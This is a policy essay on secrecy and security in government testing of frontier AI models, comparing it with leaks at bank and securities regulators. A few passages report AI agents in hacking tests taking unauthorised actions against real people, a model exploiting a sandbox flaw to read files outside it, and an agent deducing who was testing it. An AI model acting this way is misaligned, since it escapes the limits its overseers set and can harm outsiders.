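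Secrecy can also give defenders time. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a limited group of organisations so that they could look for weaknesses before the public got a version of the model. An evaluator's private warning can serve the same purpose. Suppose testers discover that a new model can break into a program many hospitals use, and that the hospitals need three weeks to install a repair. If the evaluator announces this immediately, attackers can target any hospital that hasn't yet installed the repair. Telling the program's maker first can give most hospitals time to install it before the finding becomes public.

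That argument supports delaying publication, but it is a weak case for permanent secrecy. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly tell the maker privately and publish later, often after 90 days. The deadline matters because a maker that expects no publicity may never fix the flaw. The executive order sets no date for publishing what officials learn.

The oldest reason for secrecy in banking doesn't apply to AI. Tahyar traces confidential examinations to the nineteenth century, when a rumour could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. A bad report could therefore ruin a bank that would otherwise have survived. Publishing that a model's safeguards are weak doesn't make them weaker, though it may lead more people to try to break them.

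### Reasons for publication

A government that is the only one to know how different developers' models compare can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose an evaluator tests ten models and breaks the safeguards of four within an hour. If it publishes only the six good results, every statement it makes is true, but a reader will think that no model failed when four did.

American officials have reasons to publish results selectively. The administration wants American AI to lead the world, so a report that a Chinese model is behind or unsafe helps its case. A report that one American company's safeguards are much worse than another's could embarrass a firm the administration needs. The assessment CAISI published in July, after the halt, was of a Chinese model, Kimi K3. An innocent explanation is that anyone could download the model's weights, so CAISI had no promise of confidentiality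 to keep.

Secrecy could also hide bias against a company. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has played companies off against each other and punished AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. In early 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly, according to Transformer, because of its hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Neither episode shows that anyone altered a test result. But a company that had fallen out with the government could not easily prove that a secret result was unfair, because it would have nothing to compare the result with.

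General distrust of the administration adds to this. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites cuts to federal agencies and susceptibility to outside interests as reasons to doubt the administration's ability to oversee AI. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

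Mistakes may be a more common danger than misuse, since they need no bad intentions. The NSA's director has authority to set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside this process has the expertise and access to catch an error.

A mistake could easily happen with a secret threshold, since AISI found that a better scaffold alone can raise a model's hacking score by nearly ten percentage points. If the threshold were 50 tasks out of 100, a model that solves 45 with a basic scaffold might solve 54 with a better one. A technical choice that no outsider can see would then decide whether the model counts as dangerous. People know about AISI's own mistakes, such as its misconfigured hacking test, because AISI wrote about them.

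Secrecy also leaves buyers without test results. Hickok points out that many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure won't know how the models performed. Budd praised CAISI's reports on DeepSeek because they helped businesses avoid unsafe models, and the same reasoning should apply to a hospital choosing between two American models. The Associated Press compared AI testing with the government's crash tests for cars, whose results are public. The comparison is only partly fair, because an account of how a safeguard failed can help someone defeat it, a risk that crash ratings don't carry. A simple grade that left out the method would be much closer to a crash rating.

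Members of Congress have a similar problem. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for them and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some members could ask for a classified briefing, but they couldn't repeat what they heard when arguing for a new law. Congress is considering how much money and power to give CAISI, but the best evidence of CAISI's usefulness is mostly secret.

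### What closeness to the White House could bring

Some people told the Associated Press that bringing CAISI closer to the president could raise its profile and perhaps its budget. Their argument is reasonable, because CAISI has had little influence where it is.

In June, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced the company to withdraw it. According to Transformer, CAISI's then director, Chris Fall, was familiar with the model's technical abilities. But the decision resulted from a contest among people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, and CAISI's tests seem to have made little difference. No federal official is legally required to consider CAISI's findings, but advisers might use them if they saw them every week.

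Money is harder to promise because Congress controls the budget. Transformer put CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. Kratsios has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, and Jay Obernolte, a congressman sponsoring a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, 2026). But a House committee's ceiling limited one bill to $20 million. The president's support could persuade some members to raise that figure, though others might not want to give more to an office they saw as the president's own.

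That bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would also write CAISI's existing duties into law. Transformer argues that this would help protect CAISI from political pressure. The bill would not by itself make anyone follow CAISI's advice.

Britain's experience suggests that an evaluator can work closely with political leaders and still publish. Jade Leung advises the prime minister while working at AISI, which has continued to release unwelcome findings. In the US, the officials who would gain closer control of CAISI include one who had already stopped its reports. A public rule about who may delay or change a report, and for how long, would reassure critics more than keeping the staff in a different building.

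### The older complaint about bank supervisors

Bank supervisors have long worked in secret, and Tahyar's main complaint in her Senate testimony was that this confidentiality protects them as well as the banks. Congress and scholars see so little of the supervisors' work that they can't tell whether it deserves praise or blame. Tahyar is a lawyer who represents banks, which often want supervisors to have less freedom, although she testified in a personal capacity.

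Tahyar also argued that supervisors use examinations and horizontal reviews to make policy that ought to be public. For example, when supervisors worried about loans to heavily indebted companies, they first sent banks confidential letters. The banks could not tell their customers that the letters existed, or why they were refusing certain loans. Supervisors later published guidelines and invited comments on them. For years the Fed also relied on what she calls "secret lore", unwritten principles that staff passed on by word of mouth, to decide when an investor controlled a bank. It proposed formal rules only in April 2019, a week before she testified.

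The American AI framework could develop in the same way. A software company that fails to become a trusted partner can't look up the requirement it missed. If its competitor gets a powerful model several weeks earlier, the company has suffered a loss under a rule it has never seen. Developers could also change their models to satisfy what they believe the NSA wants, and lawyers who had worked on previous cases would know more about the real rules than anyone who had only read the order.

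Banking history also gives some reason to doubt claims that disclosure would be disastrous. When supervisors first created their main system for grading banks, they didn't tell even a bank's own managers its grade. The agency that insures US deposits didn't make banks' standard financial reports public until 1972, and then only to people who asked and paid a search fee. Disclosures like these once seemed shocking and are now routine, which suggests that officials tend to keep secrets after the original reason has faded. Still, not every secret is safe to publish, and a bank's accounts contain nothing as dangerous as a working jailbreak.

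Tahyar wanted to keep confidential supervision but limit it to what the safety of a bank or the financial system requires.

### What each side would withhold

The two sides agree on more than the lawsuit suggests. Allen wants the government to test advanced models rigorously, and Hickok supports stronger cyber defence. Budd asked for CAISI's research to be released, but welcomed the NSA's expertise in the same letter. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that the administration will publish some results. The two sides disagree mainly over which parts of the work have to stay secret. The table compares what the administration withholds with what its critics' own arguments would still justify withholding.

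| Material | What the US administration withholds | What critics could accept withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The hacking test and the threshold for a covered model | Exact tasks and attacks that still work |
| Named results | CAISI's reports since June, with at least one exception | Results on unreleased models and unrepaired weaknesses |
| Industry-wide trends | Any trends in CAISI's unpublished results | Figures that would expose one developer |
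| Rules of use | The whole framework and the trusted partners' names | Confidential customer lists |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a compromise on methods, in which the hacking test would be classified but outsiders with security clearances would check it. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They don't depend on developers for money, so they have no financial interest in whether a particular model counts as dangerous. Agencies would still make the final decision.

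The Federation concedes that this would take time and money. A ten-day check would use up a third of a 30-day access period. The centres also wouldn't be fully independent, because the Pentagon funds them and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They could probably catch a badly designed test, but might hesitate to challenge a decision that senior officials strongly wanted. The public would still have to trust people whose work it couldn't read. Publishing a general description of the method, including the number of attempts and amount of computing each model is allowed, would reduce how much the public has to take on trust and give attackers very little help.

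Whether to publish results that name developers is the hardest question to settle, and the right answer changes over time. Before a model's release, its score is a commercial secret, its weaknesses may be unrepaired, and customers can't yet buy it. After release, customers need the information and attackers can test the model themselves. Publishing a weakness helps attackers much less once the developer has repaired it, unless other companies' models share it. A rule that required publication after release and repair, or by a final deadline at the latest, would address most of the security argument. Developers would still fear coming last, and an evaluator without legal powers has to take that fear seriously.

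Trends should be easier to publish. Legislators can use AISI's doubling time for hacking tasks to judge how quickly a law could go out of date, and it doesn't help an attacker choose which model to use. The main difficulty is that an average of a few developers' results can still reveal an individual developer's result.

The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules on who may see the results, what they may do with them and how officials choose trusted partners. The Federation proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and the federal cyber-defence agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. For example, one criterion might be that the applicant maintains software that hospitals depend on, and publishing that criterion would not help anyone attack a hospital.

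The government says it can't safely separate and release any part of the seven-page framework. Some of those pages may well describe the threshold for dangerous models, which could be worth protecting. It is much harder to see how disclosing officials' promises to developers about confidentiality and permitted uses would endanger the country. Publishing those promises would also help developers, because a company can more easily hold officials to a public promise.

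## Whether one evaluator or several should hold the results

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, Britain's evaluator, until US agencies had tested them. It reportedly withdrew the request in October. For a few weeks, a foreign government was helping to decide which models AISI could see before release. Sharing the results among several bodies would make the comparison across developers less vulnerable to that kind of pressure, but it would also create more places from which the results could be stolen.

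### The American request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to selected American organisations. The generally available Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model, but it blocks some sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos 5.1 lets vetted researchers do. By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing before launch, although similar American organisations had. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

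Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies. Neither side disclosed whether AISI would get the model later, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

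The government's role became public on 24 September, when Politico reported the request and traced it to Cairncross's office. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, while OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

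The request seems to have covered more than Mythos. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September.

The security reason makes some sense. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, the government that gets it first has a head start on repairs. It is less clear why a British team testing the same model would slow American repairs. A leak from either AISI or an American agency could help attackers.

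The claim about a standing policy is hard to reconcile with earlier practice. AISI had tested Mythos 5, as Ticong points out, even though that model was also available only to selected US organisations after a government review. The claim could still be consistent with that test if the policy only determined who tested first, and US agencies had finished testing Mythos 5 before AISI began.

Anthropic may also have had its own reason for not having AISI test its next model. In July, AI agents that AISI was testing for hacking ability took unauthorised actions against real people outside the test. AISI recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of them involved Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some external hacking tests and tightened its controls. Ticong doesn't establish that this is why AISI didn't test the next model, and Anthropic did let at least one outside partner test Mythos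 5.1. Anthropic disclosed that this partner saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed-off test environment) to read files outside it.

### What has happened since October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), describes only a request, which a company could in theory refuse. The president's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the news of the reversal at first depended on one newspaper.

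Later events support it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November with its hacking safeguards off. OpenAI launched the model in mid-November. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card and lists a section on testing by AISI.

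Both companies therefore appear to be sharing new models with AISI again. These two cases don't show whether Google DeepMind is doing the same, and the White House could still make the same request about the next model.

### How much one missing developer matters

The results of AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, show how much a comparison depends on which models it includes. The test is a simulated company network that took AISI five months to design, build and secure. Earlier networks had a weak path for models to find, but this one has no deliberate way in and follows many recommended defences. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

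That is an enormous change, but all three models come from OpenAI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for no other company, though the institute expects to test other developers' models. It may have tested OpenAI's first for an ordinary reason, such as timing. Until it tests the others, the Zero Energy results can be used to measure how fast OpenAI is improving, but not to tell whether it is ahead of other developers.

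When one developer does not take part, the evaluator loses a larger share of its comparisons than of its results. Five developers form ten pairs and four form six, so losing one of five removes a fifth of the results and two-fifths of the comparisons. In general, losing one of *n* developers removes 2/*n* of the comparisons.

The damage also depends on which developer is missing. An evaluator without results from the weakest of five companies still knows what the best models can do, but one without the leader's results will underestimate how far the field has advanced. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a missing leader four months ahead of its rivals could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as any the evaluator had seen a model complete.

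The evaluator can fill part of the gap by testing a model after release, like any other customer. This testing works badly for a model such as Mythos 5.1, because the public version blocks some of the work that a hacking test needs to measure. It also comes too late for the developer to fix its safeguards before launch.

Because access is voluntary, a developer can create such a gap by declining to send a model. The September request shows that a foreign government can create one too, even when the developer might be willing to cooperate. AISI is especially vulnerable because most leading developers are American. Google DeepMind is based in London, which might give Britain some influence over what CAISI receives, but its parent company is American.

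A British law requiring access would overcome a developer's reluctance, but perhaps not the White House's. If the US government again used export controls against a new model, as it did in June, a British demand for that model would force its developer to break either US or British law.

### Four ways to hold the results

A government could have one national evaluator hold all the results, or several evaluators could each hold all or part of them. Private auditors could also do some of the evaluation work. The table compares these arrangements.

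| Arrangement | Completeness | Independent checking | Cost to developers | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national evaluator | Good if every developer takes part, but with nothing to fall back on | None built in | Lowest | One place holds everything |
| Several evaluators, full copies | Best, because one may have a model that another lacks | Strong if each runs its own tests | Highest, unless they work at the same time | Every evaluator holds everything |
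| Several evaluators, a part each | Nobody has the whole picture | Weak, because the parts don't overlap | Moderate | No single theft takes everything |
| Private auditors | Poor if each developer hires its own | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Fees and staff time | Every auditor is another holder |

A plan for each evaluator to hold a full copy of the results does not guarantee that any particular government will have them all. AISI and its American counterpart agreed in 2024 to share access to models, but that did not prevent the September request. An administration that wants a British evaluator to wait for a model is also unlikely to send that evaluator the American test results. But with two evaluators, at least one public body would still have tested the model.

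AISI has looser ties with other countries. In May 2026 it agreed to work with its Australian counterpart on good testing practice and to share research findings, and in June it published a joint statement with Germany. It also belongs to an international network that met in Seoul to discuss how to test AI. These arrangements help evaluators use similar methods, but they do not give each partner a copy of every developer's confidential results.

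### Why a second tester is useful

A second evaluator is most useful when it designs its own test, because holding a copy of someone else's results does little to check them. If AISI had sent the results of its misconfigured hacking test to five other governments, all six would have believed that no model could solve it.

GPT-6 Astra is a good example because Irregular, a private security-testing firm, also examined it. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on short network-attack tasks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and 52% and 51% on avoiding detection. The difference was much larger on Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never got in. Someone who saw only the other scores might think the new model was a modest improvement.

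The short tasks were probably too easy to separate the models, since a score can't rise above 100%. Irregular also ran longer scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra solved one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Irregular still concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI's later result makes that conclusion less reassuring, although a network can follow many recommended defences without being fully hardened. An official who had read both reports would know roughly where they disagreed and could ask for a test to settle it.

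Separate tests can also confirm a developer's judgement. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", a threshold in its safety policy. AISI concluded that its own test results supported that rating for both Astra models.

Testers are rarely fully independent of each other. AISI has worked with Irregular on research into how much computing power a hacking test should allow, so the two may share some assumptions. Joint testing by AISI and CAISI saves developers time, but it is a weaker check than two separate tests.

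### What testing twice costs a developer

The computing is cheap. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 12 such runs would cost about $2,000. They would take nearly eight days if run one after another. AISI finished in four days, which suggests that it ran several at once.

Having several evaluators takes more of developers' staff time and causes more delay. Developers have to prepare model versions without safeguards, provide secure access, answer questions and respond to the testers' findings. Three evaluators could each ask for all of this, though a shared list of documents and a common way of connecting to the model would avoid some of the repetition.

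The order of testing affects how much time is left for tests and repairs. Suppose a developer sets aside 30 days before launch, and US agencies and AISI each need 20. If both start at once, the developer has ten days left for repairs. If AISI has to wait for the US agencies to finish, it gets only ten of the 20 days it needs, and the developer has no time before launch to fix what AISI finds on the last day. The September request would have pushed developers towards the second schedule, so it could have weakened AISI's tests even if AISI had eventually received every model.

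### How the risk of a breach adds up

Each additional evaluator that holds the results adds another chance of a theft or leak. If each holder had a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year (an invented figure), the chance of all the results being exposed would be 5% a year with a single evaluator.

If three evaluators each have a full copy and a 5% chance of being breached, a thief needs to succeed only once to get everything. The chance that all three stay secure is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the chance of losing everything rises to about 14%. If each evaluator holds a different third, the chance of losing something is still about 14%, but a breach at one evaluator exposes only a third of the results. The expected share lost is then 3 × 5% × ⅓, or 5%, the same as with a single evaluator.

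| | One evaluator | Three full copies | Three holders of a third each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing anything in a year | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| Chance of losing everything | 5% | 14% | 0.0125% |
| Expected share lost | 5% | 14% | 5% |

Over ten years, one evaluator would have a 40% chance of at least one breach, and three would together have a 79% chance. Old results lose much of their value, so evaluators could reduce the damage from a breach by deleting details they no longer need.

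These figures assume that breaches are independent, so that a breach at one evaluator doesn't change the chance of a breach at another. That is doubtful if the evaluators use the same cloud company or testing software, or if one foreign intelligence service is attacking them all. If all three were always breached together, the risk of losing a full copy would fall from 14% to 5%. If each evaluator held only a third of the results, the chance of losing everything would rise from one in 8,000 to one in 20.

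The 5% risk could also differ between evaluators. If one of the three had a 10% risk, the chance of losing a full copy would be about 19%, so a government that shares its results has to care about its partners' security as much as its own. Every additional evaluator also has to protect itself against the AI systems it tests, as well as against spies. AISI once put an AI agent in a sandbox and found that it could identify the institute by name, infer who was operating it and reconstruct a timeline of some research.

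### What a split would give up

The benefit of dividing the results depends on how evaluators divide them. Suppose six developers take part and each of three evaluators tests two. Six developers form 15 pairs, but each evaluator can compare only the two companies it tests, so the evaluators can make three comparisons and nobody can make the other 12. A thief who broke into one evaluator would get a third of the results but only one of the 15 comparisons. This division would protect the comparisons mainly by preventing the governments from making most of them.

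Officials could instead divide the work by subject, with one evaluator testing hacking, another biology and another safeguards. Each could rank all six developers on its subject, but so could a thief who broke into that evaluator, and the stolen third of the results might contain the most valuable information in the whole collection. Officials could also miss dangerous combinations, such as a model that is the best at hacking and has the weakest safeguards, unless someone brought the results together.

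The US has moved partly toward having several evaluators, because Trump's June order gave security agencies their own hacking test while CAISI continued to test models. If these agencies share everything they find, several parts of one government will hold the full results. Otherwise the results will be split among them, and the president's advisers could lack a complete comparison across developers.

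Two evaluators that each run their own tests on every leading developer's models seem better than one evaluator or many. In the invented example, the second evaluator raises the yearly risk of losing a full set of results from 5% to just under 10%. That increase matters, but a single evaluator can make a mistake that nobody else can notice, or lose access to a developer for reasons it can't control. A third or fourth full set adds about as much risk as the second and probably much less new information. Evaluators in other countries could receive conclusions and warnings without the underlying results.

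### Private auditors as additional holders

Some evaluators outside government also hold private test results. Irregular has its results on GPT-6 Astra, and the Mythos 5.2 system card includes a report from METR. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the American developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September and which Butcher describes as self-regulation.

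The list includes Meta, which has announced no agreement with AISI or CAISI, so auditors may reach companies that government testers don't. An auditor who spends months inside one company could also learn much more about how it works than an evaluator that receives a nearly finished model. But an auditor with only one client can't compare it with other developers. Not every auditor will test models, either, and some might only check whether a company follows its own safety procedures.

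Auditors could still end up with pooled results by accident. If only four firms have the skills to do this work, at least two of the six companies will have to share an auditor. That firm would know how its clients compared, and its staff might later work for a competitor or an investor. Shared auditors would need a separate team for each client, or at least strict rules about who could see more than one client's files.

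The more familiar problem is that when a company chooses and pays its auditor, it can replace one that is too critical. A government could reduce the pressure to be lenient by approving the list of auditors or requiring a company to explain why it dismissed one. Like other private testers, auditors also don't have access to governments' secret intelligence. Officials could share it with them, but the auditors would then have to protect it too.

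The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first contracts may therefore have to settle what an auditor can take away, how long it can keep the material and whether it can work for a rival.

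## How confidential supervisory information has leaked or been misused

The oldest AI evaluator is only three years old, so nobody can yet measure how often evaluators will lose control of their results. US financial regulators have held companies' secrets for much longer. A former employee and hackers have obtained some of those secrets, and some of the regulators' staff have used such secrets to make money.

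### The New York Fed papers that reached Goldman Sachs

Rohit Bansal spent about eight years at the New York Fed, where he led supervision of a mid-sized New York bank. In July 2014 he joined Goldman Sachs, which was advising that bank on a possible merger. The New York Fed had barred him for a year from taking pay from the bank he used to supervise. Goldman's outside lawyers decided that the restriction covered only direct contact with the bank, so he could still work on its affairs inside Goldman.

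Bansal's friend Jason Gross, who still worked at the New York Fed, gave him about 35 documents on about 20 occasions, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*. The Federal Reserve Board's *Order Regarding Cross Motions for Summary Disposition* (2021), a judge's ruling in the Fed's case against Bansal's boss, Joseph Jiampietro, explains what happened next.

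On 18 August 2014, Bansal emailed Jiampietro parts of a draft guide that Fed examiners were testing. It covered how to judge a bank's risk management, a subject on which the Fed had published no rules. Bansal warned that the guide was "highly confidential". Three days later, Goldman gave another bank a presentation with passages copied or paraphrased from the guide.

In September, after dinner with former colleagues, Bansal told Jiampietro that regulators would not raise the New York bank's grade for management, a decision that could delay its merger. The bank was due to hear this the next day. Phone records show that Jiampietro spoke to Bansal for ten minutes that night and, within a minute of hanging up, called the bank's finance chief for an hour. He denied passing on the grade in that call, but the judge did not find his denial credible. The next day he told colleagues at Goldman about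 the grade.

After about two months at Goldman, Bansal circulated another confidential document during an internal call, which led Goldman's compliance staff to investigate. They also learned of a large pile of bank documents on Jiampietro's desk, which he said he had never read. Goldman fired both men a week after the call and reported the theft to the New York Fed, which apparently had not noticed it.

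Jiampietro admitted that client banks had also been giving him confidential supervisory information before Bansal arrived. He said he had not known this was forbidden and that his colleagues received such information too. The Federal Reserve Board (2016) found that Goldman had lacked adequate rules and training since at least 2012.

Goldman, which had used the stolen information to seek advisory work, paid far more than the individuals did. New York's financial regulator fined it $50 million and banned it from some advisory work for three years, according to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*. The Federal Reserve Board added a $36.3 million penalty in its August 2016 *Order to Cease and Desist*. Bansal got two years' probation and a $5,000 fine. Kass (2016) reported in *Ex-Fed Staffer Dodges Jail After Leaking Docs To Goldman* that Gross got probation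 and community service. The Fed barred Bansal from banking for life in 2015 but did not do the same to Jiampietro until April 2022 (Federal Reserve Board, 2022).

### The intruder in a regulator's email

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises America's national banks. According to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), it supervises 1,010 institutions, including banks that hold about two-thirds of all US bank assets.

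Around May 2023, an intruder began reading OCC staff's emails through an account with administrator powers over the email system. The intruder probably had access to about 148,000 emails, according to a letter from four trade groups (SIFMA, 2025). The OCC didn't notice for about 21 months. Microsoft, which hosted the email, spotted the activity on 11 February 2025, and the OCC shut the account the next day.

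Two weeks later, the OCC (2025) announced that the incident had affected a "limited number" of accounts and that there was no sign it had affected the financial sector. In April the OCC told Congress that the emails included "highly sensitive information" about banks' finances. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that some banks learned from the press how serious the breach was. The OCC requires banks to report their own serious computer incidents within 36 hours.

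Besides financial figures, the emails may have contained assessments of weaknesses in banks' computer systems. Banks regularly send these assessments to the OCC, and they could help someone attack the systems. By mid-April the OCC had not told banks whether the intruder had taken any of these assessments. Nobody had publicly identified the intruder either, so it was impossible to tell who had gained from the breach.

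JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to Robertson and colleagues' sources. Citigroup, which was under a formal OCC order to fix other problems, kept sending it. OCC examiners could still read documents at the banks' offices, but a former OCC enforcement lawyer called the pause a "historic" act of defiance. After a similar breach, an AI developer could go further and stop sending the evaluator its unreleased models.

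The four trade groups wanted banks to keep sensitive data on their own computers, where examiners could read it but not copy it. According to SIFMA's summary of the letter, *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses*, they also advised against centralising data that could affect whole industries. AI developers could adopt part of this idea by hosting their unreleased models and letting evaluators connect to them. That would protect the models and the documents about their safeguards, but not the comparison across developers, which the evaluator creates and has to store.

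Developers should also be careful about relying on an evaluator's general security rating. The OCC received a "Level 4" rating, the second highest of five, in a government security audit for the 2025 financial year, the same year it discovered the breach. An outside firm also found no advanced intruder in the OCC's on-premise network in April 2025, but the breached account was in Microsoft's cloud, as the OCC had explained in a letter to banks that month. A developer would learn more by asking where the evaluator keeps its comparisons and who has tried to break into that system.

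### Stolen company results from the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, runs EDGAR, a system companies use to publish their results. A company can first submit a test file to check that the system will accept its real one. Some companies put their actual, unpublished earnings in these test files.

The SEC alleged that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got around the login controls of its EDGAR filing system in 2016 and copied test files. Hackers also sent SEC employees emails that appeared to come from colleagues and installed malware on their computers, prosecutors told Insurance Journal (2019). Between May and October 2016, traders in the United States, Russia and Ukraine bought or sold shares before companies announced their results. They traded ahead of at least 157 announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

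The SEC detected an intrusion in 2016 but learned only in August 2017 that it might have led to illegal trading. Its chairman at the time, Jay Clayton, disclosed this the following month. The SEC and prosecutors brought charges in January 2019. Two of the traders and a company one of them controlled later agreed to settle, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020).

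Companies could have prevented much of this damage by putting invented figures in the test files, because the SEC did not need real earnings to check the format. An AI evaluator needs real results, but it can leave out details that a task doesn't require. For example, a technician checking whether a hacking test ran properly needs the model's answers, but not the developer's name or the planned launch date.

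### Too many people with access

Staff can also expose information they already have access to. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) discovered that an employee had sent confidential records to a personal email account. The breach affected about 256,000 consumers and 46 institutions, according to the Federal Reserve OIG (2025), the inspector general for both the Fed and the CFPB. In 2025 the inspector general recommended seven improvements. The CFPB agreed with all of them but did not set a timetable for any.

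The same watchdog found that people at the Fed could see more confidential information than their assignments seemed to require, according to National Mortgage News' *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs*. Officials can fix some of this by giving each examiner access only to information about the banks they work on, but a team that compares banks needs information about many of them.

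An AI evaluator has the same difficulty. It could let testers see only the model they are testing and have a few people combine the scores. But the testers might then miss a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

### Trading by regulators' own staff

*Stock Picking Skills of SEC Employees* (Rajgopal and White, 2014) examines whether SEC employees made unusually good investments. Rajgopal and White used a freedom of information request to get records of employees' trades from August 2009 to December 2011. They calculated the returns an investor would have earned by buying what the employees bought and betting against what they sold, adjusting for overall market movements and other common influences on share prices.

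The imaginary investor beat the expected return by about 4% a year across all securities and about 8.5% a year on US shares. The gains came from the sales, because the shares employees sold tended to fall afterwards. The shares they bought did not do unusually well. Employees also tended to sell a company's shares shortly before the SEC took enforcement action against it.

Some of this apparent insider trading has an innocent explanation. The SEC replied that its rules often required employees to sell a company's shares before working on a matter involving that company. An employee who followed this rule would sell before an enforcement action and avoid a loss without meaning to profit from confidential information. The study therefore shows that staff benefited from the timing of their sales, but not how many of them broke the law.

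An AI evaluator could avoid this problem by making staff sell their shares in developers when they join, before they know any results. If staff had to sell only when they started testing a company's model, their brokers, or anyone else watching, could infer from the sales that a new model had arrived.

Some officials have traded illegally. Robert Brian Thompson, an examiner at the Richmond Fed, pleaded guilty in November 2024 to insider trading in shares of banks that his employer supervised. He made 69 trades in seven companies over more than three years and gained about $770,000.

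An earlier case at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is closer to AI testing because it involved products awaiting release. Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, used an internal database to learn whether the agency was likely to approve companies' new drugs. He traded before at least 27 announcements and made more than $3.6 million, using accounts in other people's names. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2012.

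Confidential information about a drug is often worth more to an investor than confidential information about an AI model. One approval can decide the future of a small drug company, while a single test score will rarely move the share price of a company as large as Microsoft or Alphabet. But an evaluator may also learn that a model can break into a smaller company's software, and that company's shares could fall sharply when the news comes out. Prediction markets such as Polymarket have also taken bets on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month, and someone with results from several developers would have a large advantage. An evaluator's rules on staff investments should therefore cover prediction markets and other companies' shares as well as developers' shares.

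### Telling only some people

An official can do harm by disclosing information even without being paid for it. In March 2014 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) briefed a newspaper early about a planned review of old pensions and other long-term policies at several insurers. The resulting article made the review sound wider than the FCA intended. Insurers' shares fell sharply when the market opened, but the FCA did not publish a correction until the afternoon. An independent inquiry later criticised the briefing and the slow response.

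The FCA damaged the insurers, apparently without meaning to, by giving one news outlet partial information about a review it had not yet begun. An official who disliked a particular company could do the same deliberately.

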